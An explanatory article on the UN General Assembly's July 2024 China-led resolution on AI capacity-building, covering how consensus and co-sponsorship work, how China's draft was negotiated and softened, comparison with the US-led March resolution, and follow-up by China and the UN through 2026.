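# The UN General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building: China's proposal and American support

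## The two UN resolutions on AI of 2024 and what adoption by consensus means

On 1 July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", which China had proposed. In UN usage, capacity-building is help that enables a country to develop, use and govern a technology itself, such as training, infrastructure, finance and shared knowledge. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, but none asked for the resolution to be put to a vote. The United States, China's main rival in AI, co-sponsored it.

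A little over three months earlier, on 21 March, the Assembly had adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The United States led that resolution, China co-sponsored it, and again no state asked for a vote. Fortune (2024) interpreted the two resolutions as evidence that the two governments had begun to cooperate on AI, and the consensus on both as "widespread global support for their leadership". How far that interpretation is correct depends on what a resolution does and what a state commits to by co-sponsoring one or letting it pass.

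### What a resolution binds anyone to

Neither resolution legally binds governments. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run simulated UN conferences, states that Assembly resolutions are not legally binding on member states. The Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the exceptions: the UN's regular budget, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. AI is not among them, so a government can ignore the July resolution without breaking any law, and sponsoring it created no additional legal duty.

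According to drafting guidelines from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, every resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, the organisation's civil service. UN staff therefore have to write the report that the July text "requests" from the Secretary-General, but governments don't have to share knowledge and technology when it "encourages" them to.

A resolution is essentially one long sentence that names the organ, then gives the preambular paragraphs and then the operative ones, according to the United Nations (2018) instructions for submitting drafts. The preambular paragraphs give reasons and concerns ("Recognizing", "Noting with concern"), and the numbered operative paragraphs state what the Assembly decides or asks. China's text has fifteen of each. Neither kind binds a government, but delegations bargain over both, partly because later texts build on earlier ones. For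 instance, the preamble of the July resolution reaffirms the American resolution of March.

### Silence, consensus, sponsorship, reservation

Adoption by consensus takes seconds. The Assembly's President asks, "May I take it that the Assembly decides to adopt" the draft, and if nobody objects, the draft is adopted. States can take part in several ways, and news reports tend not to distinguish between them.

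A state can let a resolution pass by consensus simply by not objecting, even if its delegate is silent or out of the room. Joining a consensus is more deliberate, because the government has looked at the negotiated text and found nothing in it bad enough to force a vote. It need not agree with every paragraph. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the same guide, a government with "even considerable objections" may join a consensus because most other states want the text, though it would have found it hard to vote in favour. Joining and not objecting look the same from outside because, without a vote, there is no list of who was for and who was against. Unless a state speaks up, nobody reading the record can tell whether it agreed or was indifferent.

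This is a reason to be wary of the larger claims made for both resolutions. Consensus shows only that no member objected aloud, which is less than Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, claimed after the March adoption when she said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". It is also routine, since by the UN's own figure roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass this way. The press release *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* records that on 1 July the Assembly adopted three others by consensus, creating a World Fair Play Day, a World Kiswahili Language Day and a World Conjoined Twins Day.

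Consensus gives each state some leverage while the text is still being negotiated, because any state can end the consensus by requesting a vote. Sponsors who want consensus will make concessions to get it. But if one delegation demands too much, the majority can call a vote and win it, and may then take the concessions back. In July 2024 the United States could have denied China a consensus, but if most developing countries still supported China, it probably could not have stopped the resolution, which needed only a simple majority.

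Co-sponsoring goes further than any of this. A state co-sponsors by formally adding its name to the draft, either electronically or from its desk in the hall, until just before the adoption. The UN guide calls this giving the draft "strong support" and describes sponsors as the text's owners, who decide on changes to it. A state that signs in the last days is an owner in name only, because there is nothing left to change. The published resolution does not list the co-sponsors, but the meeting record and an addendum to the draft do.

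Finally, a state can join the consensus and put a reservation on record in what the UN calls an explanation of position. This is a speech of up to ten minutes, given from the delegation's seat, on what the state dislikes or how it reads a clause. The UN guide describes this as open to states that are not sponsors, so a government that sponsors a draft gives up the usual way of qualifying its support. The main sponsor can still give its interpretation when it introduces the draft. Thomas-Greenfield did this in March, when she said that the United States understands technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. In July, China introduced the draft and so had that opportunity.

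### Who signed China's text

The sponsor lists are better evidence of support than the consensus, because each state had to act to be listed. China's draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is dated 25 June and lists 28 sponsors. They include China, Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela, but no Western state.

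Before the General Assembly adopts a resolution, a Secretariat official reads out the states that have signed since the draft came out. For this resolution, adopted six days after the draft, the General Assembly's library record lists 117, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and 26 of the 27 members of the European Union. Equatorial Guinea and Gabon were also on the earlier list, so the total is 143 states, which is consistent with the "over 140" in Fortune's report.

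Four in five of the sponsors signed after the draft came out. Governments normally negotiate drafts that go straight to the full Assembly before submitting the best version available, so the bargaining was largely over by 25 June and the late sponsors endorsed a finished text. Their signatures therefore don't show that Western governments changed their minds in those six days. Sponsoring the same draft also implies little about relations between the sponsors. Russia and Ukraine, which are at war with each other, are both on the July list, as are Iran and Israel.

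Fifty member states did not sign, including India, Mexico, Argentina, the Philippines and Lithuania, the only EU member missing. All fifty allowed the text to be adopted without asking for a vote, so their absence is not opposition. The lists include no reasons, and any further interpretation would require a statement from the government concerned.

A state that wants to make such a statement in the hall does not always get the chance. At the March meeting, Mexico wanted to explain its position on the American resolution, but the Assembly had moved on to another agenda item by the time the Mexican delegate got the floor. She said Mexico had asked in time. The President answered that the request had come after the item closed and would not let her continue, so the meeting record does not include Mexico's explanation.

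### The American resolution of March

The March text grew out of American domestic policy. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had directed the government to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from that order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. According to the same note, the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no process towards a treaty and proposes no form of international governance. It differed from the many earlier statements of AI principles in the breadth of its support and in linking AI to development.

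That breadth took months of work. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that her government had engaged with more than 120 countries. Axios' *Scoop* on the coming adoption reports that the United States accepted comments and changes from 120. Developing countries, for example, obtained language on AI's threat to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions of fair access to the technology. Axios also reports that the ambassador had been working since December 2023 to win over China in particular.

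China joined the sponsors of the American resolution late. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), came out on 11 March with 55 sponsors, and China was not among them. China was also absent from the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which the United States and 54 co-sponsors issued on 14 March and the EU's diplomatic service published. That list was reasonably current, since it included India, which had not sponsored the draft three days earlier. On 21 March the Secretariat read out 71 more sponsors, including China. China therefore decided to sponsor the text in the final week, or at least waited until then to make its decision public. Axios expected China's support to carry the text by a large margin in a vote, but no vote was held, so the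 sponsor list is the only count of support.

| | March resolution (78/265) | July resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Date of draft | 11 March 2024 | 25 June 2024 |
| Sponsors on the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Names read out before adoption | 71 | 117 |
| Total without duplicates | 123 | 143 |
| The other power's signature | Late (China) | Late (United States) |

More than half the UN's members, 104 states, sponsored both resolutions and evidently did not see the American and Chinese texts as rivals. Nineteen sponsored only the American one, including India, Argentina, the Philippines and Lithuania. Thirty-nine sponsored only the Chinese one, including Russia, Iran, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Those five governments are all at odds with Washington and did not sponsor its resolution, but none asked for a vote on it, so they were still part of the consensus. Mexico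 is one of the 31 states that sponsored neither.

### Why China wanted a text of its own

When China signed on to the American resolution, it had already promised one of its own. The plan dates back to October 2023, when President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a statement of positions, with no members and no budget. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice in governing it, and supports discussion within the UN of an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures", the term that China and many developing countries use for sanctions and trade restrictions imposed without UN authorisation.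 This clause was clearly aimed at the United States, which had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

A General Assembly resolution could turn part of that programme into agreed UN language, and capacity-building was the part with the widest appeal. Developing countries also hold a majority in the Assembly. Most earlier efforts to set principles for AI had come from smaller groups, such as the G7 or the OECD, to which China does not belong.

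On 7 March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that China would submit a draft resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The American draft was dated four days later and adopted two weeks after his announcement, so China needed sponsors for its own text while it was deciding whether to sign the American one. The dates fit an exchange of favours but do not prove one. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters on 1 July that the two texts were complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building, and he thanked the United States for its positive role.

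## How China's first draft became the agreed text

In spring 2024, China circulated a draft resolution in which it criticised sanctions, stressed national sovereignty and left out human rights. The finished text, which it submitted on 25 June, kept only one line of the criticism of sanctions, which was ambiguous. It no longer contained the word "sovereignty", and it mentioned human rights in five places.

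Governments negotiated these changes behind closed doors. The main account is Colum Lynch's *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (2024), published on 21 May, during the talks, by Devex, a news outlet that covers international development. Lynch reviewed China's draft and quotes phrases from it but does not reproduce it, so a phrase that is in the final text but not in his article may have been added later or may have been there from the start. He is categorical only about human rights, which he reports the draft did not mention.

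### The talks, from spring to 1 July

After the Assembly adopted the American resolution in March, Tao Wang, a spokeswoman for China's UN mission, confirmed China was preparing its own. According to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*, she said it would complement other countries' initiatives and that China would work with member states to reach consensus as soon as possible.

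By the middle of May, delegations were negotiating the draft. China had hoped for a vote before the end of the month, but diplomats told Lynch that the talks would probably continue into the summer. They did, and the Assembly adopted the resolution about a month later than China had wanted. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions four rounds of consultations among member states, plus bilateral exchanges. Neither Xinhua nor Lynch dates the rounds or describes any draft between May's and that of 25 June, so the order of the changes is unknown. The UN General Assembly's draft of 25 June has the same wording as the adopted resolution, so the negotiators had made all their changes by then.

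According to Lynch, the American and European delegations objected in May that the draft was "unbalanced" because it failed to stress the defence of human rights. The United States also said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions, and that it opposed a central UN role in governing the internet. When Lynch asked the State Department about the Chinese draft, a spokesperson replied that the March resolution had already "fully" addressed capacity-building and the digital divide, with an emphasis on human rights, implying that the Assembly didn't need a second text.

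Many other delegations disliked having two rival resolutions. They saw the resolutions as an attempt by the two biggest powers to impose their visions on everyone else and to prejudge the Global Digital Compact, a wider UN declaration on digital cooperation that all 193 members were negotiating at the same time. Lynch does not name these delegations.

### Sanctions

In its draft, China expressed "deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures and called on countries to refrain from "unilateral economic, financial or trade measures" that could hinder AI innovation. The American chip restrictions were again the obvious target.

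The adopted text contains none of these phrases. Instead, the General Assembly notes with concern in the preamble that "actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter" could hinder AI development and global cooperation. No operative paragraph mentions sanctions or unilateral measures, although China later used a different clause, on the business environment for AI, to criticise American restrictions.

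Both sides could accept the line against illegal actions because they disagree about which actions are illegal. China holds that sanctions without UN authorisation violate international law, so in its view the line covers them. It can cite a UN page that describes unilateral coercive measures as contrary to international law and the Charter. Western governments consider their sanctions legal, so they can read the line as being about something else, such as cyberattacks, and sponsor it without conceding anything about sanctions. Britain, another co-sponsor of the July resolution, has since stated this position at the Human Rights Council, where Sanders described British sanctions as lawful and objected to treating "every autonomous measure" as unlawful (*UN Human Rights Council 61*).

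Even the UN's definition may not cover the chip controls. The UN Human Rights Office usually applies the term to economic measures that one state takes "to compel a change in the policy of another State". An export ban could have that purpose, but it could also be meant to keep China from getting the chips, whatever its policy. China would also have to show that the controls were meant to change its policy before the line in the July resolution counted against Washington.

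The negotiators also had an older compromise to work from. *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*, from the civil society digital governance project CADE, describes a later UN text on digital policy with a clause on "unilateral measures inconsistent with international law". CADE traces that wording to the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The July resolution reaffirms the outcome of that review, but its own line on illegal actions leaves out "unilateral", the word that would have pointed to sanctions. The United States therefore got more favorable wording on this point than the older compromise contained.

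### Sovereignty

China's draft underscored the need to apply "sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" to AI. It also referred to technology companies respecting "the sovereignty of other States and their national legislation" when they supply AI products and services. The idea came from President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's ambassador had circulated at the UN the previous autumn. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) reproduces the initiative, which contains almost the same sentence about respecting sovereignty and obeying local laws when providing AI to other countries.

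The adopted text contains neither "sovereignty" nor "interference". The nearest equivalent is the phrase "needs, policies and priorities", which occurs four times and always refers to developing countries. China's wording would have supported a government that wanted, for example, a foreign company's chatbot to follow local censorship laws. Under the final wording, whoever provides training or money should take account of what the recipient country wants, but the wording does not cover a company's obligations to the governments of countries where it sells its products.

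China did not have to give up the principle of sovereign equality, because the resolution reaffirms the UN Charter, and Article 2 of the Charter bases the organisation on that principle. But the March resolution had also invoked the Charter, so China gained nothing new from the reference.

Lynch reports no specific objection to the sovereignty clauses, but Western delegations probably wanted them out, since many developing countries favour such language and would have had little reason to remove it.

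### Human rights

Two of the five references to human rights in the adopted text are in the titles of older documents, one of them the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other three are more substantial. The preamble says AI systems should be "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and the second operative paragraph repeats this phrase in encouraging states to put AI into their national development plans. The third operative paragraph says that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected", directly after saying the same of international law and the Charter.

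Some of this wording came from the American resolution. The opening paragraph of the July text, which reaffirms international law and recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is the same as the opening of the March draft of the American resolution, and most of the next paragraph matches too. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of the March resolution, occurs five times in China's text.

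The change to the text was large but probably a small concession for China, which in March had sponsored a resolution that, as Axios reported, explicitly applied the Universal Declaration to AI development. Refusing such language in June would have been awkward. When the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced the July text to the Assembly, he presented the human rights language as one of its features, saying that AI systems should help promote and protect human rights, according to the United Nations summary of his speech.

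The governments also did not have to agree on what the human rights clauses meant. In the talks on the Global Digital Compact, China proposed recognising economic development as the "primary and basic human right", while Western governments stress civil and political rights such as free expression. The July text does not rank either kind of right above the other. Its reference to "fundamental freedoms" makes it harder to read the clauses as only about development, but several governments that restrict speech online still sponsored the resolution.

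### The UN's role

China wanted the UN to play "a central role in shaping" a "cooperation framework for AI capacity-building", and to ensure that developing countries took part in "global governance of AI". The negotiators kept most of these words in the adopted text but applied them to different things.

The agreed text uses "central" to describe the UN's role in "international development cooperation", where it has worked for decades, in a paragraph that does not mention AI. The single framework that the UN was to shape became "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives". On AI itself, the preamble gives the UN system "an important role", but only in capacity-building. Developing countries are to have a meaningful part in "international processes and forums" on AI governance, which can be inside or outside the UN.

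This fits the American position, though not perfectly. The objection Lynch reports was to a central UN role in internet governance, which is not the same as AI capacity-building. But he also describes the Biden administration as sceptical of new UN bodies for AI and in favour of a "multistakeholder" approach. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, explains in an article on the Compact that this model lets civil society, companies and technical experts take part on an equal footing. Governments have more control when decisions are left to the UN, where only states vote. The adopted preamble mentions "multi-stakeholder collaboration" in the same paragraph as the UN's important role, so it includes each side's preferred term.

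After the adoption, Fu still described the resolution in terms closer to the first draft. He said China had wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly did not endorse a central role, though that may well have been China's aim. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* quotes him using a more modest phrase, "the important role that the UN could play", which is closer to the agreed wording.

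### Open-source AI and the North–South divide

Open-source AI is, loosely, AI that anyone can download, run and modify. China's draft encouraged states to "scale up the use of open-source AI technologies" and to share technology through "scientific and digital public goods". Lynch points out that technology sharing is popular with poorer countries, and that the proposal also reflected China's frustration with the American export ban.

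The adopted text still refers to "scaling up" the responsible use of digital tools such as open-source AI, but the Assembly encourages states only to weigh the advantages against the dangers when they do so. The preamble likewise mentions both the benefits and the potential risks of open models.

Both passages also contain the phrase "among other methods and business models". This gives open-source AI the same status as proprietary systems, whose owners sell access to a model without releasing it. Another preambular paragraph pairs equal opportunities in AI with respect for intellectual property rights. These additions suited the United States, which, according to Lynch, was pressing in the UN talks to protect technology companies' intellectual property. Lynch does not report that the United States objected specifically to the open-source clause, so the link between its position and the new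 wording is an inference. China kept the reference to digital public goods, and its mention of cultural and linguistic diversity grew into a separate clause about training language models on more languages.

The negotiators also toned down China's description of the problem. The draft called the current development of AI "extremely unbalanced" and described widening divides "between the North and the South". The final text describes divides "between and within countries", which also covers inequality inside a single country, rich or poor. But the negotiators kept the main complaint, and the Assembly still notes with concern that the divides are widening and that developing countries face unique challenges in keeping up. This part of the draft had the most appeal outside China, and no Western government is known to have opposed it.

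### The parallel talks on the Global Digital Compact

China was pursuing several of the same aims in negotiations on the Compact, which world leaders were due to approve in September 2024. Lynch had access to a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments, in which China wanted states to "refrain from abusing unilateral coercive measures" that weaken other countries' digital economies, and to stop "politicizing human rights issues" or interfering in others' affairs in the name of human rights online. China also joined Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Saudi Arabia in proposing to delete a plan for a UN advisory service on digital human rights.

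Allies sometimes disagreed. Japan, which had questioned the need for new AI institutions, also wanted to drop the advisory service, while the United States, its close ally, was open to creating it.

During the mid-May talks on its resolution, China assured other delegations that it wanted to complement the Compact negotiations, not undermine them. The final text is consistent with this. In the fourteenth operative paragraph, the Assembly "looks forward to" the Compact discussions on AI capacity-building without trying to settle their outcome. This partly answers the complaint that the resolution would prejudge the Compact, though a text with 143 sponsors was bound to be quoted in the later talks.

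The timing of the Compact talks may also have influenced China's concessions. In early May, the diplomats running them circulated a new draft that left out many of China's amendments. When the United States and the Europeans objected to similar wording in the AI resolution a week or two later, China had just seen how little support there was for including it in a consensus text. No Chinese official has given this as a reason, but it would help explain why China gave way within weeks on positions it had held since October.

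The finished Compact treated human rights much as the July resolution had. *UN avoids surrendering the internet to Russia and China for now*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, calls international human rights law a "foundational pillar" of the Compact. But it also argues that Russia and China won something important when the Compact acknowledged the General Assembly's role in digital governance. If so, China did better on the UN's role in the Compact than in its own resolution.

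### Who secured the changes

Three of the main changes match objections that Lynch reported in May: the sanctions language was removed, human rights were added, and the reference to the UN's central role no longer applied to AI. American and European pressure was probably the main cause. Lynch reported no objections to the wording on sovereignty or open-source AI, so the only evidence of Western pressure on those points is that the new wording suited Western governments better. Other delegations took part in all four rounds and may have asked for some of the same changes.

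The participants' statements don't show which countries obtained which changes. Fu told the Assembly that China had "actively taken on board the reasonable views and suggestions" of the membership, which confirms that China made concessions, but he didn't say to whom. The American mission later claimed to have shaped the text but didn't list its amendments. Neither government has said that the United States promised to sponsor the resolution in return for a particular deletion.

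China could probably have won a vote without these concessions, since it often works with the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. But the original draft could not have passed by consensus, because the United States had said it would oppose the sanctions language. China had announced consensus as its goal from the beginning, so it had a strong reason to compromise. It may also have asked for more than it expected to get, which is common in negotiations and would make the concessions smaller than they look.

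Xinhua's report in China Daily says the resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's initiative, and does not present the changes to China's draft as a retreat. Its description is accurate for the parts of the initiative about helping developing countries and giving them a larger voice, but wrong about much of the rest. The resolution omits the initiative's opposition to unilateral coercive measures and its demand that AI suppliers respect national sovereignty. It also replaces the initiative's "equal rights" to develop and use AI with "equal opportunities".

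## What the resolution asks for and what has been done

The UN General Assembly did not define capacity-building in the July resolution. It came closest in the fifth operative paragraph, where a list of measures includes technical assistance, staff training, joint research laboratories, AI capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology. Access to a foreign company's chatbot would fall short of capacity-building in this sense, because it would help a country use AI but not develop or govern it.

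The resolution sets no funding amount and no target. Its only deadline is for a report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

### The fifteen operative paragraphs

Twelve of the fifteen paragraphs contain requests. In the other three, the Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divide (the gap in access to AI and in the ability to build, use and benefit from it), supports the UN's role in development cooperation, and looks forward to other discussions.

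| Addressed to | Request | Verb | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments | Put AI into national plans and invest in it; widen access to infrastructure and skills; weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI; remove barriers for disadvantaged groups | "Calls upon" for infrastructure and skills, otherwise "encourages" | 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| Richer states | Offer more training, technical assistance, research cooperation and technology transfer | "Encourages" | 5 |
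| Developing countries | Use the help that the UN and others offer | "Encourages" | 11 |
| The "international community" | Increase financing; create good conditions for cooperation and a fair business environment | "Encourages" for financing, otherwise "calls upon" | 2, 3, 6 |
| UN agencies | Do research, report on progress, give tailored assistance | "Calls upon" | 9, 13 |
| Development banks, companies and other organisations | Strengthen capacity-building in developing countries; remove barriers | "Calls upon" for the first, "encourages" for the second | 8, 10 |
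| The Secretary-General | Report on developing countries' challenges, with recommendations | "Requests" | 15 |

By UN convention, "calls upon" is firmer than "encourages", but only the "request" to the Secretary-General is an instruction.

The Assembly used its mildest verb, "encourages", for technology transfer, the help that would cost richer countries the most. The paragraph addressed to those countries does not mention money. The request for more financing goes to "the international community, as well as relevant stakeholders", so it does not single out any government.

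The paragraph on richer states also covers "those developing countries in a position to do so". This wording suits China, which can act as a donor while still counting itself a developing country.

Several qualifiers weaken the requests further. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a technology can charge for it or refuse to share it. The joint laboratories and the UN's cooperation frameworks are "voluntary". UN agencies and development banks are to act "within their respective mandates and resources", which means the resolution gives them no new money. To do more on AI, they have to cut other work or find donors.

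*The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024), a paper for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, lists the resource gap between countries among the main obstacles to carrying out the resolution. Correa writes that closing the gap requires "substantial investment and support", but the resolution does not settle who would pay.

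### An example: computing power, staff and a language model

Suppose that a low-income country wants computing power, trained staff and a language model that works well in its own language.

The resolution offers the least help with computing power, a term it does not use. In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls on states to expand "access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills", and the country could argue that data centres count as infrastructure. It could also cite the requests for financing in paragraph 2 and to development banks in paragraph 10. But the resolution does not require any state to give or sell it chips or license their export, or any bank to lend it the money.

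Trained staff are easier to get, because paragraph 5 mentions personnel training, courses, seminars and workshops. Such training is also cheap for a donor, which could act on the paragraph by holding a one-week seminar. The country can also turn to UN agencies, since paragraph 9 calls for them to provide "tailored assistance" within their budgets.

Paragraph 7 is the part relevant to the language model. In it, the Assembly encourages states to protect linguistic diversity and to take multilingualism into account in training data, although companies, not governments, build most of the leading models. The same paragraph mentions open-source AI, which may be more useful to the country because adapting an existing open model is much cheaper than training a new one. Somebody would still have to collect and maintain enough good text in the language, and the Assembly does not ask anyone to fund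 that work.

### Comparison with the March resolution

China's ambassador called the two resolutions complementary. Both resolve to bridge the AI divides "between and within countries", and both exclude military AI.

The American text contains much more on safety. It encourages states to promote testing AI systems for risks before deployment, protecting personal data, and giving users and outsiders ways to report faults, misuse and incidents. It also calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The July resolution has no such provisions. Its drafters copied most of the American description of trustworthy AI but left out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" does not appear in the resolution.

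The March provisions still stand, because the July resolution reaffirms the March one. The July text does not call for "robust frameworks" on security and safety risks or for common standards on ethical AI, although Correa writes that it does.

Although aid is its subject, the Chinese text is in some respects weaker on aid than the resolution the Assembly adopted in March. That resolution called on states to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" financing and technology transfer. In July, the Assembly only encouraged more financing. The March text also mentions helping developing countries to "harness data and compute resources", which the July text does not.

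China's resolution mostly adds practical detail to the American text adopted in March. It lists forms of help that the March text lacks, such as joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and training courses, and it encourages developing countries to get support in writing national AI strategies. It also asks for a report, so the Assembly would have to return to the subject. The resolution is firmer on one point. In March, the Assembly recognised a need for more collaboration to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and in July it called for such an environment outright.

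The March and July resolutions are therefore "complementary" in that a government can follow both without contradiction. But the word somewhat overstates what the July text added, because the two overlap heavily on aid. The State Department exaggerated only slightly in May 2024 when it said that the March resolution had "fully" addressed capacity-building. The July text also relies on the March one for almost all of its guidance on safety.

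### What China has done since

In September 2024, China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building that China and the UN Secretariat had jointly held a first workshop in Shanghai within two months of the resolution, with representatives of nearly 40 countries. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of Chinese diplomats' speeches, quotes his account. Paragraph 5 encourages such workshops, so this was a direct response to the resolution, though the attendance figure does not show what the participants learned or could use at home. Fudan University in Shanghai mentions a third workshop in October 2025, at which one of its vice-presidents taught.

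China also published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in 2024 and set up a Group of Friends for international cooperation on AI capacity-building. Such groups are informal coalitions of governments that promote a topic together at the UN. In his speech, Wang promised short and medium-length training programmes, online and in person, and cooperation with developing countries on AI infrastructure.

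The largest specific pledge came almost two years later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). He also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and to develop AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

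Five thousand places is a modest number. It comes to 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each member of the Group of 77 if China divided them equally. The figure also includes seminars, some of which may last only days.

In October 2026, China released a progress report on the action plan at a forum in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing (Xinhua, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026). According to China News Service, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the report covered two years of results, experience and examples. When a journalist asked him about it, he spoke of "major actions" but gave no figures for money, training places or computing.

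No one outside China appears to have counted what the plan has delivered. The workshop attendance figures and the account of progress come from Chinese officials, and the figures for training places and weather systems are promises. Reports by news organisations outside China confirm only that Xi made his promises.

In a November 2026 commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, Beijing Normal University researcher Wan Zhe says that developing countries still face weak infrastructure and a shortage of skilled people. Wan urges a move from short training courses abroad to a regular supply of locally trained staff. This implies that short courses have been a large part of the help so far, though Wan does not present the proposal as criticism of the government.

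### What the UN has done since

It is unclear whether the Secretary-General has produced a separate report in answer to paragraph 15. The Assembly asked him to write it "within existing resources, processes and documents", so he could include the material in another report. He may have done so in his *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), which he submitted to the eightieth session and which discusses AI capacity in developing countries. But he wrote that report in response to a different resolution, from December 2023.

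The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), dated 2 July, gives a much fuller account of the problem. This report also has a different origin, because governments requested it in the Global Digital Compact, but it covers much of what paragraph 15 describes.

The Secretary-General found that 59 per cent of UN members, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. He sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from those with unreliable electricity and internet access and almost no experts to those that develop their own leading models. In the lowest two tiers, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment. He advised those countries to start with a small amount of local computing, add cloud services, and pay for both from taxes, philanthropy or aid.

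He also found that the announced money was less certain than it looked. An AI summit for Africa had resolved to create a $60 billion fund, for example, but several such announcements did not identify the source of the money. A significant share of the existing funds also served only one country or one part of a region. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

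His main proposal was a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. The fund could help a group of the least prepared countries reach the next tier in two to four years. The money could come from sources including governments, foundations, and technology companies donating 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The idea of a fund came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and the General Assembly had said in its July resolution that it looked forward to that body's final report.

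A year later, the fund was still a proposal. On 17 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments, lists the work on financing options as "completed" because the milestone only required submitting the report.

The UN made more progress with a network of AI centres, another idea from the advisory body. Institutions from around the world launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after nearly two years of preparation. Fudan University, a founding member, says the network has members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan's centre led the preparations with institutions from Senegal and India, even though India had not sponsored China's resolution. At the launch, the members were still planning joint courses and wider access to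 open computing and data. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat, called there for "more concrete and sustainable cooperation".

These developments are only partly due to the July resolution. The advisory body was already working on its recommendations when the Assembly adopted the resolution, and the Secretary-General's instructions on financing came from the Compact. The resolution probably helped keep capacity-building on the agenda, but nobody can measure how much.

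Independent figures on training exist for some programmes. The Secretary-General's report on science and technology mentions partnerships by the UN's Economic Commission for Africa to train more than 9,000 young people and educators from 14 countries, but that training is in digital technologies generally, and the report does not link it to the July resolution.

### Aid and markets

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that China's offers of training and infrastructure present a positive image to "the future markets for the made-in-China tech". They base this on 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. Development accounted for 40 per cent of the links they counted between AI and other themes, the largest share. The speeches show how China talks about AI, but not whether its aid leads to sales.

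The mechanism is plausible all the same. Engineers who train on one company's equipment know that equipment best, and their employers will often find it easiest to buy more of it. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports that Chinese firms exhibited products, including Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPod, a large AI computing system, at the Shanghai conference where Xi made his pledges. But companies exhibit at most technology conferences, so this is weak evidence of why China gives aid.

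China is also not alone in mixing aid with business. The Secretary-General's financing report suggests that companies could provide computing or training cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". It tells potential donors not to see capacity-building as charity and says that neglected regions "will become new markets". If a commercial motive alone discredited aid, it would also discredit much of the UN's plan.

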